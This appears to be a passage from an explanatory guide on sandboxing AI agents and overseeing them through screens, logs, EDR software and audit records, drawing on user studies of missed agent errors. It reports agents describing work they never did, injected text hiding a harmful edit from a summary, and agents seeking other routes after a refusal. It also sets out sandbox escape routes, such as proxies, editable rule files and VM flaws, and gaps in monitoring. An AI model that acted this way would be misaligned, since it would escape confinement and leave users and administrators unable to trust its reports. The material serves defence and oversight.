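The case concerns build servers, but the same thing can happen on a laptop, where Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting serves the same purpose as GitLab's newer option. A missing sandbox is especially easy to overlook on Windows. A developer could copy a settings file with the sandbox turned on from a Mac to a Windows laptop and not realise that Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed there unless it runs inside WSL2. Rerunning the four commands after changing computers, upgrading the system or updating the agent would reveal the problem.

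### Rules that allow more than intended

A sandbox can start correctly and still enforce the wrong rules. Running the four commands reveals some of these mistakes, but others need a separate test or can't be tested this way.

A sandboxed agent may be able to reach the internet through a service it is allowed to contact. Companies often give confined machines access to a package proxy, a server that downloads packages for them. The sandbox can contact only the proxy, but the proxy can contact the internet, so an agent that finds a way to misuse the proxy gains some of its network access. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports GitLab's conclusion that putting a service on an allowlist doesn't make it trustworthy. The `curl` test can't detect this weakness, because the sandbox would correctly refuse example.com even with the route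 through the proxy open.

The main defence is to keep the list of allowed addresses short. GitLab offers developers a ready-made list of more than a hundred recommended addresses, which is off by default. It includes general storage services from Amazon and Google, where strangers can also rent space, and GitLab warns that someone could use the listed sites to take data out. A project that needs packages from one registry should list only that registry.

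Programs on the user's own laptop can cause the same problem. On a Mac, a developer may turn on Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` setting to let the agent test a website running on the laptop. Sandboxed commands can then connect to every other service on the machine that accepts local connections. According to Anthropic, a service that doesn't require a password, such as a debugger, could carry out a command's requests outside the sandbox.

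Claude Code's list of allowed domains applies to shell commands but not to WebFetch, its built-in tool for reading web pages. The user should therefore ask the agent to open the dummy secret with its Read tool and fetch example.com with WebFetch, as well as to run the `cat` and `curl` commands. An add-on that can open files or websites needs the same check.

Exceptions that the user made earlier can also let commands run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has an `excludedCommands` list for programs that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker. Programs on the list run with the user's full access, and if one of them reads its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file first. A rule that approves a command in advance also approves retrying it outside the sandbox without a prompt. When Claude Code does ask, the prompt is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", which is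 worth looking for before approving.

On GitLab's servers, a project's setup script runs before the sandbox starts. GitLab warns that the access token of whoever started the job is available to the script, even if someone else wrote it.

If someone opens a terminal and starts Claude Code straight away, they are usually in their home folder, so the agent can change nearly all their files. The `touch` command can then write to the desktop even though the sandbox is working as designed.

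Overlapping rules are harder to predict. According to Anthropic's current guide, the rule with the narrower path applies, which would keep the Scans folder closed in the photo-sorting example. Other Anthropic documentation suggests that the folder might stay open. Testing with a dummy file in Scans would show how the installed version behaves.

A folder rule is also easy to widen for convenience. In GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, an engineer proposed letting agents write anywhere in `/tmp`, the standard folder for temporary files. Models habitually put scratch files there, and when the sandbox blocked this, the agent copied whole projects into its working folder instead. GitLab adopted the change. The reasons for it were good, but anyone opening a shared folder should first check what other programs keep in it.

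An agent that can edit the sandbox's rules file can give itself more access the next time the sandbox starts. GitLab keeps the runtime's settings in a separate folder that the agent can't change. It also reads each project's own rules only from the main branch, so an agent's edit has no effect until somebody merges it.

Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing most of its settings, even in folders where they can otherwise write, and its `/sandbox` panel lists the protected files. A user can test this by asking the agent to run `touch` on an existing settings file. If the protection fails, the command changes only the file's timestamp. The `filesystem.disabled` option removes this protection and every other file limit. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite Claude Code's settings to widen its own access.

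A downloaded project can also contain settings that weaken the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, these settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled them in their own settings. The current version prevents this but may still apply other exceptions from the project. It ignores those exceptions too if the user disables retries with the `--settings` option at startup or an administrator disables retries centrally. The four commands are therefore worth repeating in each unfamiliar project.

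### Flaws that tests won't find

In 2026, researchers found flaws in several products that could let a confined agent reach the host, as Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports. The four commands can't detect such flaws because they check only whether the sandbox enforces its rules on ordinary requests. Users can't do much to find these flaws either, but they can limit the damage.

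The simplest precaution is to promptly update the agent, the sandbox and the operating system, including the one inside a virtual machine. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that was fixed in version 0.55.0, the update of 30 November 2026. But according to the security firm that reported the Cowork flaw, Anthropic classified its report as "informative" and released no specific fix, although new Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default. People who still use local sessions can't assume that an update has fixed the flaw.

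The Docker flaw is also a reason to keep valuable credentials off the device. Docker Sandboxes kept login keys outside the virtual machine, but after a change to a third-party add-on, it could send a key to an address the developer had never approved, even if the agent stayed confined. PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread attacks but advised developers to replace any key that might have leaked.

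A developer can prepare for such a leak by giving the agent its own key that works for only one project and expires soon. Keys to a company's live website, or to an account with saved payment details, don't need to be on a laptop where an agent tries out new packages. If the agent's key leaks, the developer can cancel it without interrupting anything else.

Riskier work also needs a stronger boundary. Microsoft recommends small virtual machines for agents that process sensitive data or run code from untrusted sources. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* advises developers to use a controlled environment, such as a development container, when GitLab's command-line agent approves its own actions. A container suits unattended work on a familiar project, but code from a stranger still needs a virtual machine. In either case, the user needs a backup of the files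 shared with the agent, because the agent can damage anything inside the boundary even if the boundary passes every test.

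## What observers can and cannot see

Even when a boundary passes every test, someone still has to check what the agent did inside it. The user may watch the screen or read the agent's summary, while an administrator may rely on logs and security software. These sources overlap less than people often assume, and the agent can alter some of them.

### The live screen

A live view suits an agent that operates apps, because most of its actions appear on the screen. If the agent sorts the Pictures folder by dragging files in a window, the user can watch each photograph move. If it runs `python3 sort.py` instead, the user sees one line of text and then the result. The screen doesn't normally show network traffic, background jobs, or direct calls to an app, such as those made through Android's AppFunctions.

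On Android, the live view is a copy of the agent's virtual display, so the agent can't edit the picture. But the agent chooses which window is open and for how long. A user who looks away briefly may also have no recording of what they missed.

### The agent's own account

Many users read only the agent's final message. Unlike most other records, it gives the agent's reasons in plain words. But the model writes it, so any mistake or hostile text that affects the work can also affect the message. In NVIDIA's simulated attack, for example, injected instructions kept the message from mentioning a harmful edit. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), a security study of OpenClaw, examines the whole sequence of steps because an agent can do something unsafe with a file or tool and still finish with a harmless-looking reply.

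An agent may also report work it never did. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates tests for agents and grades each agent from records kept by the services it uses, so an agent gets no credit for an action it only described.

The harness's list of tool calls is better evidence than the model's summary because ordinary software writes the list. The two often appear in the same window, so the user has to notice which lines came from the harness and which from the model.

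### Command and network logs

A harness can save its list of tool calls as a log. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, MCP server use, and the connections that the network proxy allowed or refused. Codex sends these events in OpenTelemetry, a common format for passing records to a monitoring system.

A command log shows that a program started and what it returned, but not everything it did in between. The entry for `python3 sort.py` might show success even if the script had overwritten a dozen photographs that shared a file name. Similarly, a network log may name a site without showing what the agent sent there.

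Some data thefts leave nothing unusual in either log. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes how an agent could read hostile text in a tool's output and then send data out through a service it has permission to use. The log would show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect tool output before it reaches the model, although this adds delay and won't catch every attack.

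An agent can alter a log stored in a folder it has permission to change, but it can't take back entries that the harness has already sent to another machine. Company administrators can also lock the address that Claude Code sends its logs to, as Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains.

The services an agent sends requests to can also keep records. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tests agents with imitation email and scheduling services that run outside the agent's sandbox and log every request they receive. The closest equivalents most users have are the "sent" folder in their email and the order history in a shopping app. However, an agent that can delete emails may also be able to delete sent ones.

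### File changes

Comparing the files before and after a job shows what changed, regardless of which tool the agent used or how it described the work. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a collection of student-written tests for agents, takes a snapshot of the files before and after each run to separate the agent's work from everything else. Someone whose agent sorts photographs could similarly count the pictures in a backup and in the sorted folders. If the backup has 4,000 and the folders have 3,988, 12 are missing, even if the agent reported success.

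Comparing snapshots of the files from before and after the agent runs doesn't show which files it read, what it sent out, or whether it changed a file and then restored it. On a laptop in normal use, the comparison also mixes the agent's changes with those of the user and other programs, a problem that a test container largely avoids. The agent can't alter the first snapshot if the user keeps it outside the boundary that confines the agent. For programmers, Git's list of changes is a convenient substitute, but it omits the folders they have told Git to ignore.

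### Security software

Many employers install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers. It records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they attempt, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. It usually has higher privileges than the user's account, so an agent limited to that account can't easily switch it off.

OpenAI says these records mostly show what happened, leaving the security team to work out why. An alert that Python has moved 4,000 files could indicate an attack or routine tidying of a Pictures folder. When OpenAI's own EDR software flags something Codex did, a second AI agent reads the Codex logs, including the original request, the approvals and any blocked connections. Human staff then use its analysis to decide whether the event was normal, an honest mistake or something that needs action.

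That works because each set of records contains information the other lacks. It also requires security software that can see the agent's commands.

### Why a stronger wall can hide more

When an agent is confined by process limits, its commands run on the host's kernel, where EDR software can observe them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and looks like a single hypervisor process from the host. EDR software on the host therefore can't tell whether the agent inside is renaming photos or running an untrusted program.

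Claude Cowork's local sessions run commands in a virtual machine. When companies evaluated the product, their security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also kept the software out, and Anthropic lists this among the risks it had missed.

The virtual machine hides only shell commands and code from security software, because the rest of a local session runs directly on the laptop, where that software can inspect it. Anthropic originally ran local MCP servers inside the virtual machine too, but moved them out, partly because they were harder to audit there. The move also took them outside the hypervisor's protection.

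A company could in principle install security software inside the virtual machine. But hostile code that took over the virtual machine's kernel could disable the software or feed it false data, so its reports would be least reliable during a serious attack.

### How Cowork's audit coverage changed

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* told administrators that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, the interface companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. It referred them to OpenTelemetry instead, and warned that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't inspect the virtual machine.

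Syracuse University disabled Cowork for everyone. *Claude Cowork*, its guidance page for staff and students, called the missing audit coverage the university's most critical concern, because the only conversation history was on each user's own computer.

Anthropic made cloud sessions the default in July, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). By mid-August, Anthropic had announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve Cowork transcripts in beta (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). Each transcript contains the prompts, replies and tool activity. It is stored on Anthropic's servers, so an agent can't change it by editing files on the laptop. The announcement mentions web and MCP tool calls but not shell commands, so a transcript may not list every command the agent ran.

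By October, Anthropic had revised the June page to confirm that both the Compliance API and OpenTelemetry cover Cowork. The page no longer mentions audit logs, which still exclude Cowork, according to Harmonic Security's September update. The warning about EDR software remains and now includes cloud sessions, which run entirely outside the company's computers.

Companies have much better records than they did in June, but most of the new evidence comes from Anthropic's own software. Security teams have little more independent evidence to check those records against than before.

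### What Cowork's live records contain

In its May article, Anthropic said that administrators could retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but that this was "not the same as live monitoring". Its current guide, *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, describes a real-time stream. But Cowork logs a tool's result only after the tool has finished, so a deletion may be complete before an administrator sees it. *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)*, a help page from Nightfall, which sells data protection software, calls the stream "monitor-only".

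The events show an administrator which tool the agent used, how long it took, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved the action or existing permissions allowed it automatically. By default, they don't include the user's prompt, the command or the names of the files the agent opened. Plugins that don't come from Anthropic also appear under a placeholder name by default, even though an administrator might especially want to identify them.

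Administrators can turn on "content capture" to add these details, but only for sessions that start in Claude Desktop. It never adds them for sessions that start on the web or in the phone app, or for scheduled tasks in the cloud, which may well run unattended.

Each event carries an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so an investigator can collect everything the agent did in response to one request. The numbers that order events restart when a paused session resumes, according to Anthropic's technical reference, so a repeated number isn't in itself a sign of tampering.

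The records may also fail to show where an instruction came from. Cowork's Dispatch feature lets people start tasks from a phone. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* tested this feature and found that the logs didn't distinguish commands sent from the phone from those typed at the desktop. An investigator could not have told from these logs whether someone had borrowed an employee's unlocked phone to send a command.

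### Separate accounts and outside logs

Giving an agent its own account makes its actions easier to attribute without hiding them from the host. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that Windows links every action in the agent workspace to the agent's identity, and that administrators can track these actions with their usual event log tools. But if the agent's account deleted a folder, the log wouldn't show whether the user had asked for that.

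This approach isolates the agent less strongly than a virtual machine does, but it leaves a record on the host of what the agent does, which a virtual machine mostly does not.

Operators can also keep records in the services that manage the agent. To run persistent agents such as OpenClaw, which keep working over long periods, OpenAI combines trusted management services with Codex's sandbox, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring. If a service outside the sandbox keeps the log, an agent can't erase it even by destroying everything inside the sandbox. The log from Codex's network proxy has the same advantage.

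An outside service can observe only what passes through it. If the agent asks to run a script, the service can log the request and the output, but it can't record each file the script opens without help from the operating system.

### Four observers of the same job

The table shows what each observer can learn about a Cowork job under the arrangements that Anthropic described in autumn 2026.

| Observer | Local session | Cloud session | What may be missing |
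|---|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation, approval prompts and any changes in connected folders | The same, from any device where they sign in | What a script did between its start and its result |
| Administrator on a Team or Enterprise plan | A stream of events, with transcripts on Enterprise plans | The same | Prompts, commands and file names in the stream, unless content capture is on and applies to the session |
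| Security software on the laptop | The harness, file tools and local MCP servers, with the virtual machine as one process | Only what the Claude Desktop app does on the laptop | Commands in the virtual machine or the cloud, and the user's reasons |
| Provider | Whatever the harness sends to the model | The conversation, the commands and every file the agent opens | In local sessions, files that a script handles without returning their contents |

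People on individual plans get neither the event stream nor the Compliance API, so they have to rely mainly on the app and their own files.

The provider usually receives the most data but can't necessarily interpret all of it. For example, when Cowork uploaded files with a stranger's API key, the request that reached Anthropic's servers looked like any other customer's. Anthropic therefore put its fix inside the virtual machine, where a new proxy can check that each request carries the session's own token.

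### The privacy cost of recording more

The log details that help an investigator are often the ones employees least want their employer to read. If an employee asks Cowork to sort medical receipts while content capture is on, the company's log could contain the request, the file names and the agent's reply. Even with content capture off, the log includes the employee's email address and the paths of the folders they connected, so a folder named "Fertility clinic" can reveal private medical information.

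Content can reach the log by accident too. Anthropic warns that an error message may repeat part of the request that caused it, and that some older versions of Claude Desktop send prompts and replies if the administrator hasn't chosen a setting. Companies can filter this content out when the events arrive, but only if they know to do so. A log of full commands may also contain passwords, so it needs at least as much protection as the files the agent was working on.

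Users can't always remove the records on their own computers. Pluto Security found that deleting a Cowork session removed its screenshots but left the transcripts of child agents that the main agent had started to handle parts of the job. Those transcripts held complete histories of the child agents' tool calls, and any account on the computer could read them.

Records of an attack can spread it when AI agents read them. After Anthropic's red team tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, staff shared the prompt in Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked it up. The same danger applies to any agent that reads security logs, including the one OpenAI uses to investigate alerts, because the logs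 may contain hostile text from an attack.

### What the agent can see of its observers

A Windows session with its own desktop keeps the agent from seeing what the user has open, such as a message complaining about the agent's work, but the agent can still learn about the people running it in other ways.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by placing OpenClaw in one of its research sandboxes and asking it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute, worked out a staff member's name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, using traces that staff had not realised were so revealing. Staff removed some of these traces after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

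AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do this during an ordinary job. But it suggests that a sandbox can protect a user's files without keeping the user anonymous. An agent with some network access could then send what it has learned to an outside service, whether through its own reasoning or because of a prompt injection.

AISI also worries that an agent may behave differently if it realises someone is testing it. Anthropic wrote that in Cowork's first design, with the whole agent inside the virtual machine, Claude had "no awareness it was sandboxed". After AISI's experiment, that is risky to assume of any agent. Removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty computer can itself suggest a test.

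## How well people catch mistakes by watching

A screen or log is useful only if the person looking at it notices when the agent has gone wrong. Several research teams have measured how often people notice, mostly by showing them work with mistakes the researchers already knew about. The studies are small, but people missed mistakes in every study that tested this, and they often felt sure of work that was wrong.

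### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who could observe an agent but not steer it. They built 16 imitation websites for shopping, social media and video. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. One site had a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data, and another made an optional account look compulsory.

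Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, doing the other eight. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about dark patterns. Participants could pause or skip a recording, but they couldn't change what the agent did. The researchers counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

Participants avoided more dark patterns while watching than while working alone. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows higher avoidance rates in 10, no change in 4 and lower rates in 2. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

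Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without anyone watching, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The people who watched it did worst on those same five:

| Dark pattern | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
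| A box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| An optional account that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On the other 11 patterns, where Operator was already safe, people watching it avoided the trap at least 90% of the time. They did less well on patterns where Operator tended to leave the decision to the user.

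Skipping a recording counted as avoiding the pattern even if the participant had not recognised it. Participants often skipped because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. That caution is useful, but on a real device participants would have had to stop the agent in time.

Watching also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of responses after watching the agent, compared with 59% after working alone. One participant said that because the agent had clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Eight described switching between its written plan and the moving screen, and they often missed actions while switching.

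The participants used fictional personal details, so they risked nothing of their own. Someone watching an agent spend their own money might pay closer attention. But real websites may combine several of these tricks on one page, which would make mistakes harder to catch.

### Mistakes that pass the checks

An agent can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without much checking. Interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when the job seemed unimportant, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. Some chose to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had, including one who started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

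The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each person completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which edited the code directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a silent defect, meaning one that the task's automatic checks did not catch. In the other two, a defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

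Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In 23 attempts they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 they tested something related to the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants failed to recognise the evidence in five of these cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

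The choice of test affects whether a mistake is found. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the defect, because the total should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. Nine of the 12 people who had this task fixed the defect. In another task, the agent was meant to combine overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also combined classes that only followed one another. Only one person in 12 fixed that, yet average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both tasks.

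More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person is checking well. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. People who succeeded spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but they must have spent some of that time repairing the code.

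How thorough participants thought they had been was a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than how confident they were. Those who fixed one silent defect and missed another generally rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. It therefore seems more useful for users to ask themselves whether they checked more carefully than usual than whether they are sure.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

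Halfway through the experiment, after three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. Their success rate with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Users rarely get this kind of feedback on a personal laptop, because they can't learn from mistakes that nobody notices.

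The experiment may even overstate how well people check in ordinary use. Four of the six pieces of code each person received were wrong, which gave participants good reason to become suspicious. Users have much less reason to suspect an agent that is right nearly every time. But the tasks were short and artificial, and people may be better at checking a project they know well.

### How the display changes what people find

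If people miss mistakes because an agent's record is long and tedious, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its display lists each step in words beside a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

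In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three jobs at once. They could watch, change the plan or take over the browser. Among the attempts that finished without technical trouble, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for adding a pizza to a basket, 5 of 10 for collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 for working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

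In the one mistaken pizza order, the participant relied on the wrong record. They had added two side dishes, and the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser held only two items.

The most common problem with the aquarium passes was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it instead. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

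A user can easily miss a choice like this because nothing has visibly failed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can find important choices that the agent did not point out to the user, and locate the evidence the user needs to check them.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job:

- A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken.
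- A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots as evidence.
- A checklist showed whether the agent had met each requirement, followed by a list of the assumptions it had made.

Participants recognized that the agent's answer was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different questions, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those questions were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread one.

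For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with a display like the original. Half the answers in each group were wrong.

With the new display, correct judgments rose only from 35 to 37 out of 48 (72.9% to 77.1%). The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more of the agent's mistakes. The two extra correct judgments came from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

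Participants seemed to catch mistakes faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the old one, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. But when they missed a mistake, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

The checklist itself may have caused the problem. The researchers wrote its entries by hand, basing them on the agent's own record as an automatic version might. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Participants who trusted the ticks were still relying on the agent's account, even though the checklist looked like an independent check.

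There is better evidence that a good display helps people find facts. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built a program that shows an agent's work as a timeline and an activity feed, and clearly separates different kinds of action. They compared it with the standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people answered questions about finished jobs, such as how long the agent had spent on an activity or which files it had produced. Each person used both displays, but for different jobs.

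Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the standard dashboard, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. One score of 50% with the standard dashboard accounts for some of the gain in accuracy. Both displays contained the same categories of information, so the improvement probably came from the way AgentGUI arranged it. Participants also said AgentGUI took less mental effort.

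The two experiments gave people different tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants knew from the question what to look for and had guidance in the instructions on where to find it. They didn't have to decide whether the agent had done something wrong, or correct it while it was working. Someone looking for an unknown mistake first has to think of what might be wrong, and a clearer timeline doesn't remove that step. With only eight participants, the study is also weak evidence about users in general.

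### Before, during or after the job

People can also reduce the number of mistakes they have to catch by setting limits and agreeing on a plan before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked for the same large company as the researchers.

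Some developers used the agent's default settings. Others put a lot of work into settings before giving the agent a job, writing a file of instructions about the project or listing things the agent must never delete. They did this mainly to prevent mistakes they had seen before or could easily imagine, so it offered less protection against unfamiliar ones.

Developers also planned jobs with the agent, sometimes questioning and correcting its plan before it wrote any code. Many divided a large job into small pieces that they could test separately. This made later review easier, but they found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and the agent may then make poor decisions about those details.

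The developers rarely watched an agent live. Most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually just glanced at it. They were more likely to notice that a job was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring seemed unnecessary for small tasks because the agent finished quickly and the developer could look at the result. That reason is weaker for an agent that works for hours.

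The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of software that other people's systems relied on, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was tiring because they had not written the code themselves. If they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had also changed another part.

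To save time, many relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's explanation for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but the experiments suggest the first two are riskier than they seem. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible, and in Dissanayake's experiment every silent defect passed the supplied tests. The last shortcut gives users the least protection on unfamiliar work. One developer used an agent to write a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said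 every line "looked legit".

None of the studies here compared live monitoring with later review of the same job, so they don't show which catches more mistakes. The better choice probably depends on whether the user can still fix a mistake later. If an agent sorts a copy of a photo folder, the user can check it the next day and still have the originals, but if it sends a private document to the wrong person, the next day is too late. It therefore makes sense to watch live only the few steps that the user could not undo, and to review the rest afterwards.

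### What the studies don't test about sandboxes

None of these studies compared how well people oversee an agent doing the same job inside and outside a sandbox. Magentic-UI and AgentGUI ran their agents only in containers. Tang's participants watched recordings, and Dissanayake's used a programming tool built for the experiment. The results show how well people judged what they saw, so any conclusion about how confinement affects oversight is an inference.

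A boundary probably makes mistakes harder to catch when it hides the results as well as the agent's actions. The participant with the wrong pizza order could have found the mistake by looking at the basket. If the agent had worked in a browser the participant could not open, they would have had only the log, which was wrong.

People may also check less carefully because a sandbox makes them feel safe. The interviewees in two of the studies said they reviewed work less closely when the stakes seemed low. A user who knows the agent can't reach the rest of the laptop might treat every job in the sandbox as low-stakes, even one on the only copy of a family's photographs. These studies didn't test this, but researchers could do so by telling some participants that the agent is confined and others that it isn't.

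Confinement can also make checking easier. If an agent works on a copy, the user can compare the result with the untouched original, even after an overnight job.

### Checks against files and results

The user should decide what to check before reading the agent's final message, because a confident summary can make a wrong result seem plausible. A useful check is to look directly at the file, basket or web page for something that would be different if the agent had made a likely mistake. The table lists checks of this kind for some common jobs.

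| Job | What to check | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | The number and contents of the files, compared with a backup, and the location of a few awkward pictures | Missing, overwritten or misplaced photographs |
| Ordering food or shopping | The basket in the shop's own app, including quantities, extras and the delivery address | Items the agent reported but never added, or added without being asked |
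| Finding or comparing prices | Each figure on the seller's own website, and the conditions that apply to it | Estimated prices and wrong assumptions about the buyer |
| Writing or repairing code | A few examples whose correct answers the user has worked out separately, including one for each important requirement | Defects that pass the supplied tests |
| Sending messages | The sent folder, including recipients and attachments | Messages that went to the wrong person or never went at all |

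For code, the user should run these examples inside the sandbox and check that the agent hasn't changed the tests.

A second AI can help catch some mistakes. AgentGUI includes an automated manager, a model that turns the user's request into a list of criteria and checks the agent's record and the files it produced against them. In a trial separate from the user study, Zhao and colleagues asked small models to produce 15 files from an imitation patient record, running each model 50 times. One model's completion rate rose from 44% to 78% after one review by the manager. But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the trial shows that a second model can help with missing work but gives little evidence of whether it can recognise wrong work.

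Even a direct check can miss mistakes. Counting the sorted photographs can show that some are missing, but not that any are filed under the wrong year. Opening ten at random would reveal a common mistake but probably miss a rare one.

The user can do better by checking a photograph that the agent is likely to misfile. A 1985 print scanned in 2019 may carry only the scan date, so an agent that relies on file dates would put it in the 2019 folder. If the user picks one such photograph before the job and looks for it afterwards, they can test the agent's method in less than a minute without reading the script.

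## Stopping, taking over and undoing

Noticing a mistake helps only if the observer can still do something about it. Some observers can only watch, while others can approve actions in advance, take over the agent's work or stop the run. These four abilities depend on different parts of the system, so an observer may have one without the others.

### Four levels of control

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar range of roles, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can read logs and press an emergency off-switch. The table separates watching from stopping because many people who can see an agent have no off-switch.

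| Level | What it requires | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | A live screen or a log | Always, unless the observer can alert someone with more control |
| Approving actions | A harness that holds each tool call until the user answers | Once the user has approved an action they misunderstood, or a broad rule that covers it |
| Taking over | A session that the person and the agent share, and a way to keep the agent from acting at the same time | When the agent finishes the harmful step before the person reaches the controls |
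| Stopping the run | A command that ends the harness and every program it started | When the action is complete, or another service has already accepted the request |

Refusing an action doesn't stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. A user who refuses because the whole job has gone wrong needs to stop the run as well.

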